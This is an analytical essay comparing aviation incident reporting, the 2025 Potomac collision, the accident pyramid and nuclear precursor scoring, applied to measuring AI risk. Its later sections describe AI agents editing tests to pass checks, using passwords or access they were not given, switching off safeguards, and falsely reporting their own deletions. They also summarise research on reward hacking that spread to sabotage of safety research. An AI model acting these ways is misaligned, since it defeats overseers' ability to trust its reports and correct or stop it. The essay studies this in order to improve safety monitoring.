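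Reporting is voluntary and open to anyone in aviation, including mechanics and cabin crew. NASA does not tell the FAA who sent a report unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If a pilot breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but will not impose a fine or a suspension. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents, incompetence or anyone with another violation in the previous five years.

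William Reynard, who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, distinguished this waiver of punishment from the promise not to use a report against the person who wrote it. He judged in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that a system might succeed without the waiver but not without the promise. Immunity isn't the only motive for reporting, since about 42% of reports don't involve broken rules.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and they may telephone the reporter for details. They then remove the names and destroy the original. If a report describes a hazard that needs attention, they send an alert to whoever can fix it, since NASA cannot order a correction. By April 2026, the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports (NASA ASRS, 2026).

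Some of these alerts led to documented fixes. NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes one from 2023 about the holding pattern at a radio beacon, where aircraft circle while they wait. The FAA found that one of its published charts and the chart its controllers used showed different directions for the pattern. It said it should have the charts corrected by October. An ambiguous chart had also helped mislead the TWA crew.

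In another case, pilots over the California desert complained of blinding light from the mirrors of a solar power plant that the FAA had approved. ASRS issued an alert, and the complaints also reached the state's energy commission. The mirrors were eventually repositioned. A narrow list of reportable events would probably not have included this hazard.

NASA says the number of accidents the system has prevented is unknowable, and Reynard wrote that it is impossible to document a non-event.

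### Why the reports cannot give a rate

ASRS reports are much better at showing that a hazard exists than at showing how common it is. The FAA warns users of the database that the reports "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". Whether someone files a report depends partly on whether they know about the system, how serious they think the event was and how much they want immunity. NASA doesn't verify the reports.

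The number of reports can change without a matching change in danger. Reports to ASRS rose from about 400 a month in its early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. The 39% fall in reports in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, was not evidence that each flight had become safer.

NASA tried to solve this problem by surveying more than 29,000 pilots about the incidents they had experienced. A survey can include pilots who would never have filed a report, so in principle it could have measured rates. But a 2009 review concluded that nobody should use the results to measure rates or trends in safety (Wood, 2009, *Safety survey yields unreliable data*). A more reliable count would have to come from instruments.

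### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River with a regional jet that was about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. PSA Airlines was flying the jet for American Airlines. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The approach to runway 33 crossed Route 4, a helicopter corridor that followed the river's east bank at a maximum of 200 feet. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report by the federal government's independent National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), shows that a helicopter at 200 feet over the bank would pass about 75 feet below a plane on the normal glide path, and that the gap shrank if the helicopter strayed over the water. Army pilots assumed that the altitude limit kept them clear of airliners, but the FAA had not designed the route to do so. Controllers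 relied heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other.

The investigators soon found that close encounters had been common. In preliminary findings released on 11 March with urgent recommendations, the NTSB (2025) called the arrangement an "intolerable risk". Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport handled 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings. On 15,214 occasions, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. The final report confirms these figures.

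Many of the encounters in the larger count may have been routine ones in which the pilots could see each other, since a nautical mile is about 6,000 feet. Radar doesn't show whether they could. The 85 very close encounters are stronger evidence of danger, and all involved arriving planes. They amount to about one in 11,000 operations, or 0.009%, although the share in the final report's table is 0.004%.

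In March 2025 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system, according to FlightGlobal. The final report makes clear that the counts came from radar. They were the result of a look-back search, which means a search of old records for events that nobody reported when they happened. Other records contained far fewer encounters:

| Record | Airliner–helicopter encounters near the airport | Who had access |
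|---|---|---|
| Army near-miss reports | 0 (October 2019 to February 2025) | Army |
| ASRS reports | 33 (1988 to 2024) | Anyone |
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | 85 (February 2020 to October 2024) | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 (March 2013 to March 2024) | FAA, ASIAS |
| Cockpit orders to climb or descend | 78 (2021 to 2024) | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Radar, at the wider distance | 15,214 (October 2021 to December 2024) | FAA, ASIAS |

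The ASIAS programme pools safety data from the FAA, airlines and others. The 85 pilot reports are a separate count from the very close encounters on radar, which also happen to number 85.

Pilots sent their airlines about 18 of these reports a year. Radar detected about 4,700 encounters a year at the wider distance and 26 at the closer one. The reporting fraction was about 0.4% if every encounter at the wider distance deserved a report, but it could have been nearly 70% if only the closer ones did. The comparison is loose because the reports and the radar may have captured different events, but it shows how much a reporting fraction depends on what people consider worth reporting.

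### Encounters that nobody reported

The Army's reporting system provided no warning. Military aircraft made 79% of the helicopter flights on the Washington routes near the airport, but the Army's database held no near-miss reports from the area. In the year before the collision, pilots in the brigade involved filed no hazard reports. The NTSB found no sign that they feared punishment. Safety officers handled most of the paperwork and spent most of their time on matters such as occupational health.

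Many helicopter pilots may also not have known there was anything to report. When a helicopter without a collision-avoidance system sets off an airliner's, the alarm sounds only in the airliner. The FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter's operator afterwards. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had been setting off these alarms.

PSA required its pilots to report any instruction from the collision-avoidance system to climb or descend. But the system does not give those instructions below 900 feet, where a sudden descent could put the aircraft into the ground. A plane about to land on runway 33 could therefore pass very close to a helicopter without its pilots having to report it.

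### Reports and radar data that nobody put together

The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to most of the records in the table, but its officials later acknowledged that they had missed the signs. Part of the trouble was that the measure easiest to compare between airports was reassuring. Collision-avoidance systems gave 13.9 orders to climb or descend per 10,000 flights near Reagan National, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. ASIAS had identified some risk near two bridges further from the runways, but the altitude cut-off hid the pattern closer in.

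The FAA also had an automated system that searched radar data for risky encounters. Between June 2022 and May 2025, it sent 874 cases from the area to human reviewers, who classified none of them as near midair collisions, which the FAA defines as aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other or a crew reporting a collision hazard. Another set of radar data contained 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes between 2018 and February 2025. The reviewers did not normally look for voluntary reports about the same event. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, which was the wrong test because a legal encounter could still be very dangerous.

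Some of this looks more obvious in hindsight than it was. The 85 pilot reports were among 16,116 about the airport, and the 90 mandatory reports were among 172,518. The investigators knew what to search for, as did the researchers who went back to the rofecoxib data. There was also no standard measure of proximity for comparing airports, so it is hard to tell whether 15,214 encounters would have stood out. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA create such a measure and a public database of close encounters.

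### A warning that the FAA turned down

Controllers had sought changes to the helicopter route years before the 2025 collision. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at the airport's tower formed a working group on helicopters. The group proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport, and repeated the recommendation in later years. Members recalled that senior managers gave them little explanation of why nothing changed.

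The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because hotspots were a category for ground movements. FAA rules required an annual review of each helicopter chart, which might have raised the problem again, but the agency could not produce a record of any review for Washington.

On 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts. The NTSB's statement of probable cause included the placement of the route, the failure to review routes and available data, and the failure to act on earlier recommendations.

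These failures call for different remedies. Reports might have helped the Army, which had none. The FAA needed to combine the reports and radar data it already had, and to check how close aircraft came to each other as well as whether they had followed the rules. The controllers had already identified the place and the danger, and further reports would probably have gone to the same managers. Ignored alerts also played a part at OpenAI in July 2026.

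### When a near miss looks like success

Controllers at Reagan National were under pressure to handle more traffic, and they described a habit of "making it work". Each time a plane and a helicopter passed safely, the habit appeared to succeed. Psychologists have studied how people conclude from outcomes like these that a practice works.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to judge the manager of an imaginary spacecraft project. The story had three versions, and in all of them the manager made the same decisions, including skipping important checks because time was short. In the first, the mission went smoothly. In the second, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. In the third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants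 rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had no problem, and much more highly than the one who lost the spacecraft.

In a second experiment, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms were more willing to take the risk. The researchers had told participants the odds of damage, so the earlier storms should have had little effect on their decision.

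The way people describe an event can reverse the effect. In later experiments on hurricanes and oil drilling, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became less cautious when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but more cautious when they saw it as one that almost happened.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory. It used records of 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 to test whether each airline had fewer accidents after different kinds of experience. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses that showed clear signs of danger, but not after those that didn't. Because the method compares each airline with itself over time, lasting differences between airlines cannot explain the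 result. The study is still observational, though, and it does not address whether airlines with more minor incidents also have more deaths.

Most of the encounters over the Potomac were of the less obvious kind. There had been 15,214 in 39 months without a collision. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with one collision in every 5,000 encounters, or nearly one a year at 4,700 encounters a year. The record therefore did not prove that the arrangement was safe, though it could easily look as if it did.

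### What AI would need to borrow

Aviation's reports are useful partly because most of the reporters are professionals. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent more than half of the reports ASRS received. Pilots spend years learning what a normal approach looks like, so they can recognise an abnormal one even if it ends safely. Most AI users have no such training. A customer may notice that a software agent deleted the wrong file, but not that it used a password without permission. Engineers at AI companies are better placed to notice, but they may hesitate to report a failure to an agency that can punish their employer. The FAA's six months without a report suggest that voluntary reports of this kind should go to a body without enforcement powers.

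Standard operations also make deviations easy to see. The altitude limit on Route 4 was 200 feet, and radar data showed that 260 of the 523 helicopter flights along the northern stretch over about a year exceeded the limit there at least once. No one had to judge whether the flying was reckless. An AI agent that can write software, book travel and answer email has no single correct path to compare its actions with. Its developer can still set fixed limits, such as which files it may open or which computers it may contact, and count how often it crosses them. These counts would miss harm that an agent caused while staying within its limits, as the FAA's reviewers missed danger in legal flights.

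AI developers have an advantage in recording exposure because their servers can log every request and every agent action, including the uneventful ones. But each company holds only its own logs, and a business that runs a downloaded model on its own computers may share nothing with the developer. An industry-wide count would need something like ASIAS, and the Washington case shows that pooling data doesn't ensure that anyone asks the right question about it.

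Aviation also has investigators who work for neither the airline nor the regulator. The NTSB could collect evidence from the Army, PSA and the FAA and publish a comparison that none of them had made, though it complained that the FAA repeatedly failed to provide requested information. Outside investigators of AI failures would often need logs held by the company under investigation, and without legal powers they would depend on its cooperation.

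AI failures may be harder to explain than to count. ASRS was designed to find out why people make mistakes, and Reynard thought the best way was to ask them. In more than 70% of the reports received by the mid-1990s, analysts could identify an admitted human error. Investigators can also ask an AI model why it did something, but its answer may be plausible but wrong. To find the real cause, they would need to rerun the model under varied conditions or examine its internal workings, which is possible only if someone has kept that version.

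Old records also become harder to interpret. The investigators examined 366 collision-avoidance orders recorded within ten nautical miles of Reagan National over two years, and could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123. An AI company that deletes its logs after a month to protect users' privacy would leave investigators with even less evidence.

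## The accident pyramid: do small failures predict large ones?

Disasters are too rare for safety managers to estimate risk by counting them, so they often count minor accidents instead and assume that the risk of disaster rises and falls with them. They rely on the accident pyramid, the claim that minor events, serious accidents and disasters occur in stable ratios and share causes. If the pyramid holds for AI, the small failures people notice every day already provide plenty of evidence about catastrophes that haven't happened.

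### Heinrich's missing data

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the original ratio in 1931. He estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. In 1969 Frank Bird calculated another ratio from about 1.7 million accident reports by almost 300 companies. For every serious injury, he counted 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that only damaged property, and 600 near misses. The near-miss figure came from interviews, because companies kept few records of events that did no damage.

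Nobody can check Heinrich's figures. According to Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, even the fifth edition of Heinrich's book had to rely on the earlier editions alone. The size of the original study is uncertain too. Heinrich's fourth edition mentions "over 5,000 cases", while Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, put it at about 50,000 incidents. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* gives 550,000, of which 1,666 were major injuries and 48,334 minor ones. Splitting 50,000 in the ratio 1 to 29 gives those two numbers, so somebody may have calculated them from the ratio. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) says it is also unclear whether the accidents came from one workplace or a whole industry.

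Heinrich also kept changing his description of the 330 accidents without explaining why. In 1931 he said they all had the same cause. In the second edition he called them similar instead, and in the third he said they were of the same kind and involved the same person. Manuele objects that the ratio can't hold for many kinds of accident. For example, it would give a builder who steps backwards into an open shaft on the tenth floor a 10 in 11 chance of being unhurt.

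The injuries at the top of the pyramid can also be less serious than the label "major" suggests. Heinrich counted an injury as major if it was reported to an insurer or a state compensation official, and as minor if it was a scratch or bruise that needed only first aid. A cut that needed stitches could therefore be major. Even a perfectly reliable ratio of 300 to 29 to 1 would be of little use for predicting deaths, and even less for predicting explosions.

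### Three claims in one diagram

People use the pyramid to claim that the ratios are stable, that small and large events share causes, and that reducing small events reduces large ones. Any of these can be true without the others. If a mine doubles its workforce, cut fingers and deaths may both double, even if they have no causes in common. Worn brakes cause both minor and fatal crashes, but the ratio between them depends on how fast people drive. And a company can reduce its count of minor injuries by handing out gloves, or by making workers afraid to report, without removing any cause of death.

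Shared causes matter most for early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that an AI system that takes instructions too literally will fail at unimportant jobs first. They are assuming that failures at unimportant and important jobs have the same cause, but they don't need the ratio between the two to be stable.

The evidence against stable ratios is strong. Manuele cites American insurance data on injured workers, in which small claims fell much faster than large ones between 1999 and 2003. Claims below $2,000 fell about three times as fast as claims of $10,000 to $50,000, and about five times as fast as claims above $50,000. In Finnish construction, the ratio moved the other way. *Rakennusalan työturvallisuuden kehitys* (2023) found that severe accidents had become less common over ten years or more, while small ones were about as common as before.

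### What 27,446 mines show

Yorio and Moore ran the largest of these tests. They examined whether the incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next, using 27,446 American mines that had operated for at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2012. American mines must report their injuries to a federal agency, along with certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as explosions, floods and roof falls. The data included 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year.

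The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 1.10 means each additional incident was associated with 10% higher odds of a death the following year. Yorio and Moore first tested each kind of incident on its own, then tested all of them together, along with the number of hours employees had worked.

| Incident in the previous year | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
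|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

In the middle column, every kind of incident predicts deaths, as the pyramid implies, but most of the effect disappears in the last column, which adjusts for exposure. Large mines have more of everything, including deaths, so the incident counts had in large part been measuring exposure. Ordinary injuries, which made up most of the data, predicted almost nothing after the adjustment.

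Events that hurt nobody predicted deaths, while most injuries did not. About three quarters of these events were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which could easily have killed a miner standing underneath. Yorio and Moore speculate that such events have more in common with deaths than the typical injury does. A rockfall in an empty tunnel is a better warning of deaths than a twisted ankle, even though it does less harm.

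Sorting injuries by lost working time gave the pyramid more support. After adjustment for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 days to injuries in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines that lost none. Mines that lost 16 days or fewer were no different from those that lost none. Yorio and Moore conclude that there is no fixed ratio between lesser incidents and deaths, but that a mine that reduces its lesser incidents should expect a decline in deaths "of an unknown proportion".

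The data don't establish the second half of that conclusion, because the study didn't examine what caused the incidents or what happened when managers tried to reduce them. Mines with worse rock or worse management could have more incidents and more deaths year after year. Issuing better boots at those mines would reduce injuries but wouldn't make the roof any safer.

### When fewer incidents go with more deaths

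Some studies have found the opposite of what the pyramid predicts. In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, Dekker and Pitzer (2015) cite work by Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) on Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991. The correlation between incident and death rates was −0.82, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Dekker and Pitzer take this to mean that building sites with fewer reported incidents had more deaths, and they consider the idea that incidents and deaths share causes nearly refuted.

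Underreporting could also explain the correlation. An employer can discourage workers from reporting a sprained wrist but can hardly hide a death. If workers report the smallest share of minor injuries where safety is worst, dangerous employers will have few reports and many deaths, even if both kinds of accident have the same causes. The dates also suggest that the correlation may compare years rather than sites. If so, any two trends that happened to move in opposite directions over those 15 years would have produced it.

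Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang looked for a similar pattern among major American airlines in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). For each airline, they calculated the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed, and compared it with the airline's rate of non-fatal events from January 1990 to March 1996. The correlations were all negative, ranging from −0.10 for minor incidents to −0.34 for serious accidents. Passengers were, if anything, slightly safer on airlines with more non-fatal events.

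I would not read much into this, because Barnett and Wang also show that an airline's record of deaths is a poor guide to its safety. The large national carriers had only 15 accidents that killed passengers between 1987 and 1996. USAir's death risk in that decade was about five times that of the other carriers, but it had been about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. The differences between the carriers were no larger than chance could produce. If an airline's record of deaths is mostly luck, no count of incidents can predict it well, even if incidents and fatal accidents share causes. There were also only about ten major airlines, and with ten data points, chance alone gives a correlation at least as strong as −0.34 about one time in three.

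Their advice holds despite this problem. They argue against ranking airlines by their non-fatal incidents, but say safety staff should study every incident for lessons. An ambiguous chart is worth correcting after one report, whether or not the airline that sent it has had many others.

### Accidents of the same kind

Separating accidents by what caused the harm makes the conflicting results easier to understand. The Dutch government funded a database that makes this possible. *Which management system failures are responsible occupational accidents* describes how its builders sorted about 9,000 labour inspectorate investigations into 36 types of hazard, such as being struck by a moving vehicle. By 2018, the database held more than 30,000 workplace accidents and 330 accidents in which dangerous substances escaped (Bellamy, 2018). Linda Bellamy argued in 2015 that studying small accidents can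 help prevent large ones, provided that both involve the same type of hazard. By this reasoning, a small gas leak is evidence about a large one, unlike a fall from a ladder at the same plant.

Winge and Albrechtsen (2018), in *Accident types and barrier failures in the construction industry*, found that the mix of accident types in 176 Norwegian accidents changed with the severity of the injury. They attributed this to the hazard and the amount of energy involved. A slip on a wet floor and a fall from scaffolding may both begin with a misplaced foot, but the fall releases far more energy.

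*Preventing Industrial Accidents* argues against abandoning the pyramid, because Heinrich's work has been very important to safety practice and theory. Heinrich's claim is much more plausible if it covers only accidents of the same kind, which is how he worded it from the second edition of his own book onward. Manuele treats the new wording as a reason to doubt that the data ever existed, since Heinrich would have needed files on more than 4,500 harmless accidents, grouped by type and person. Manuele may well be right, but that only discredits Heinrich's numbers. He accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where there is a powerful source of energy, such as a vehicle or a live cable.

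### Texas City: counting the wrong small events

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's oil refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack open to the air, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The refinery's injury rate had looked good by industry standards. But that rate mostly reflected everyday accidents to individual workers, such as sprained backs, and the precautions that prevent those do not stop a tower from overflowing.

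The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent system had released flammable material in eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004. Across the refinery, leaks and spills rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Most of them injured nobody, so they did not affect the injury rate. The small leaks did precede the large one, but managers were watching the injury rate. This makes Texas City better evidence for Bellamy's version of the pyramid, though it is often cited against the pyramid.

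Dekker and Pitzer use the Macondo oil well in the same way. Its blowout in 2010 killed 11 people after six years of supposedly incident-free work. They argue that such a record can do harm, because people come to feel invulnerable and have a reason to keep bad news to themselves. That is plausible, but the case is weaker evidence than it seems, because critics chose it for its striking contrast and nobody has counted the rigs with equally clean records that never blew out. Even if disaster struck one rig in a thousand each year, nearly every rig would go six years without one.

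### Ten thousand reports with two causes

Suppose a company receives 10,000 reports about its AI agent. In 9,990 of them, the agent made a careless mistake, such as misreading a date (cause A). In the other ten, it switched off a safeguard that was blocking its task (cause B). Assume that one in a million failures from cause A turns into a catastrophe, and one in a hundred from cause B.

| | Reports | Chance that each becomes a catastrophe | Expected catastrophes |
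|---|---|---|---|
| Cause A | 9,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00999 |
| Cause B | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| Both | 10,000 | | 0.10999 |

Removing cause A completely would reduce reports by 99.9% and expected catastrophes by about 9%. Removing cause B instead would reduce reports by 0.1% and expected catastrophes by 91%. An executive with a target for reducing reports will therefore choose to remove A.

Reports can even fall while the risk of catastrophe rises. Suppose a new version of the agent makes 90% fewer careless mistakes but switches off safeguards twice as often. Reports drop from 10,000 to 1,019, which makes the new version look safer, but expected catastrophes rise by 83%.

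Knowing the two probabilities would prevent this mistake, but the reports don't contain them. If none of the 10,000 failures has led to a catastrophe, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about one in 3,300 on the chance that any given one of the 9,990 careless mistakes turns catastrophic. For the ten disabled safeguards, the exact formula gives a bound of 26%. Multiplying each bound by the number of reports gives nearly equal results, 3 catastrophes for A and 2.6 for B. The clean record therefore gives almost no reason to worry about B more than A. The reason has to come from knowing how the system works and which protections were left, which is how nuclear regulators score precursors.

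The company must also be able to tell the causes apart. Manuele read more than 1,700 workplace incident investigation reports, written by supervisors and investigation teams, and found that about 80% gave inadequate information about causes. An AI user typically sees only that the result was wrong, and a careless mistake may look exactly like a deliberate shortcut.

### Which AI failures share a cause with loss of control?

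Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer correct them or shut them down. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can trace its causes as the investigators did at Texas City. But researchers can ask whether a loss of control would also require the causes of a common failure, and whether removing those causes would make a loss of control less likely.

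**False statements** are the most common of these failures, and most of them look like cause A. A language model learns to produce plausible text, and its training may reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. It can invent a court case with no aim of misleading the reader. A better search tool would prevent many such errors but would not change what the model does with a password. But false statements can also undermine oversight, because people supervise AI agents partly by reading the agents' accounts of their own work. An agent that deletes a file and then reports that the file was never there has also made a false statement, and a habit of hiding mistakes would be serious in a more capable system. A database that files both kinds of error under "inaccurate output" will have thousands of invented court cases for each denied deletion.

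**Cheating on tasks** more plausibly shares a cause with large failures. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair some software so that it passes its tests, and the agent edits the tests instead. Developers train agents by rewarding results that pass a check, which can teach an agent to satisfy the check by any available means. One such means is gaining influence over whoever runs the check, so the training that leads an agent to edit tests could also produce one that works against its supervisors.

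Whether cheating predicts other misbehaviour may depend on how the model was trained. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which a team at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those tasks, and sometimes tried to sabotage research on AI safety. But when the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model went on cheating and most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

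That supports a shared cause for small and large failures but undermines the idea of a stable ratio between them. Two models cheated at similar rates, but only one was broadly untrustworthy, so nobody could have told them apart by counting cheating reports. It is also doubtful that reducing the reports would reduce the danger. If a developer penalises the cheating it catches, the agent may learn to stop cheating or to cheat in ways that are harder to catch, and reports would fall in both cases.

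**Unauthorised actions** are the closest AI equivalent to the leaks at Texas City, because a loss of control would consist largely of such actions. In Bellamy's terms, the hazard is the same. The protections that have to stop an agent from using a password nobody gave it, or from contacting a computer it was told to leave alone, would also have to stop a catastrophe.

Many of these reports will still have ordinary explanations. The instructions may have been vague, or an administrator may have left a password in a shared folder and the agent used it to finish the job. Such an agent might stop as soon as someone told it to, whereas a loss of control requires a system that keeps going after being told to stop. In that case, clearer permissions would eliminate most of the reports without affecting the few agents that ignore permissions.

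A simple count leaves out most of the information that separates the serious cases: whether the agent had been refused permission, whether it tried again after being blocked, and whether it concealed what it had done. The nearest equivalent of energy in an industrial accident is what the agent could reach. An agent that ignores a refusal in an empty test folder does no harm, but one that ignores a refusal when it can change its own monitoring software could disable the means of stopping it. A reporting form that covered only damage would record neither event.

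## Nuclear reactor precursors: estimating a disaster that has not happened

Core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to melt, is too rare to measure by counting. American power reactors have run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island in 1979 without another case. By the rule of three, that record shows only that the rate is below about one in 1,300 per reactor-year. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that international guidelines set a target of no more than one in 10,000 at older plants and one in 100,000 at newer ones. Showing in this way that even the older plants meet their target would take about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage.

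Nuclear analysts estimate how close lesser events came to core damage. For each event, they ask which safeguards still worked and how likely those were to fail, rather than assuming a stable ratio between small events and disasters, as the accident pyramid does. Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates for an AI catastrophe because there are no past cases and no precise model to base them on. Nuclear analysts also had hardly any past accidents to work from, but they did have models of the reactors.

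### How the regulator scores an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, a few months after Three Mile Island. The programme had an unusually good supply of reports because the law requires plants to report failures of safety functions and the NRC keeps inspectors permanently at every site. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) called compliance "virtually absolute", unlike the reporting of drug side effects.

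The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. A contractor checks each report against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside electricity or the failure of an emergency generator, and drops about 85% of the reports. An NRC analyst then reviews the rest. A rough calculation with pessimistic assumptions is often enough to show that an event was minor.

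For the remaining events, the analyst takes a computer model of that plant and enters the equipment failures that occurred. Everything else keeps its normal failure rate, including equipment that worked on the day. The analyst also estimates whether the crew could have repaired the fault or found a way around it. The model then gives the probability that the core would have been damaged. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment on any event that counts as a precursor.

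The general name for this result is the conditional catastrophe probability, the probability that a given precursor would have ended in catastrophe, computed from a model of the remaining safeguards. The NRC calculates it in two ways. If something disturbed the plant, such as a power cut, it is the chance of core damage given that disturbance. If a safeguard was broken but wasn't needed during that time, it is the extra chance of core damage while the safeguard was broken.

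A broken safeguard counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. For a disturbance, the threshold is one in a million or the plant's score for a standard loss of cooling, whichever is greater, because the NRC wants to exclude routine shutdowns. In March 2024, for example, a transformer fire shut down the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The event scored six in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so it was not a precursor. Any event that scores at least one in a thousand is a "significant" precursor, which the NRC must report to Congress.

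Plants filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 were precursors. An inspection found a tenth, which the plant had not reported. Six of the ten involved emergency diesel generators that would not have worked properly if needed, for between 93 and 274 days.

### A small event tree

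The models are built from event trees. An event tree begins with a disturbance and splits at each safeguard into a success branch and a failure branch. Models of real plants are huge. The one for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 starting events and over 10,000 pages of documentation. The logic is easier to see in an invented plant with only three safeguards.

Suppose this plant loses the outside electricity that runs its cooling pumps. Two diesel generators should start, and either one can power the pumps. Each generator fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the crew has a few hours to restore power before the core overheats, and the crew fails to do so one time in ten.

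| Situation when outside power is lost | Generator A fails | Generator B fails | Crew fails | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known to be wrong | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.00004 (1 in 25,000) |
| A has failed | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 (1 in 500) |
| A has failed, and B may have the same fault | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 (1 in 50) |

The second row shows the basic calculation, in which one failed generator makes core damage 50 times as likely as before. In the third row, the mechanics find that a bad batch of fuel stopped generator A, and B's tank may hold the same fuel. The score is ten times as high, although nothing else has changed.

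Now suppose generator A is broken for three months and outside power never fails. If the plant loses outside power once in 25 years on average, there was a 1% chance of losing it during those months. The score is that 1% multiplied by the difference between the first two rows, or about one in 50,000. The event is a precursor, even though nobody at the plant would have noticed the fault until the generator's next test.

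### From scores to an accident rate

Adding up the scores gives the number of accidents that the precursors would have produced on average. Dividing by the exposure gives a rate:

estimated core damage frequency = sum of scores ÷ reactor-years

Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years without an accident and report 75 precursors.

| Score | Number of precursors | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 60 | 0.0006 |
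| 1 in 10,000 | 14 | 0.0014 |
| 8 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.0080 |
| All | 75 | 0.0100 |

The estimate is 0.01 divided by 1,000 reactor-years, or one accident in 100,000 reactor-years. Without the scores, the same accident-free record would have shown only that the rate was below about three accidents in 1,000 reactor-years. That bound is 300 times higher than the estimate, and the difference comes from the models.

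The table also shows a weakness of the estimate, which is that it can depend heavily on one event. Here one event contributes 80% of the total, and without it the estimate would be five times lower. Real data are similarly concentrated. Of the 74 precursors at American plants between 2015 and 2024, two, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk.

### The dispute over the first estimate

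Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, applied the method to about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They reviewed 529 closely and identified 169 precursors. They estimated 1.7 to 4.5 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, far above the estimates from most models of individual plants. Three Mile Island alone accounted for about half of their estimate. The report's preface includes the question of whether anyone could have said in early 1979 that such an accident would happen once in four years or once in a hundred.

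The industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, replied that the estimate was 30 times too high. It complained that the event trees did not match the real equipment and gave operators too little credit for improvising. But *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an NRC memo (Minogue, 1983), points out that the institute's own calculation counted reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the precursors from those later years. The calculation also assumed that the repairs made after Three Mile Island would work.

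Minogue, who directed the NRC's research, argued that without Three Mile Island and the two other worst events, the precursor estimate was not inconsistent with the average from published plant models, about three in 10,000. He assumed that plants had fixed the causes of all three. Leaving them out is reasonable for predicting whether those events will recur, but it removes the best evidence of how often plants encounter problems that nobody has yet fixed.

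The later record allows a rough check. At the rate estimated for the 1970s, 4,000 reactor-years would be expected to produce between 7 and 18 core damage accidents, but there were none. Either the plants became much safer or the estimate was too high. The programme's next estimate, for 1980 and 1981, was 1.6 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of no accident in 4,000 reactor-years is about 53%, so the record is consistent with this estimate, but also with much lower rates.

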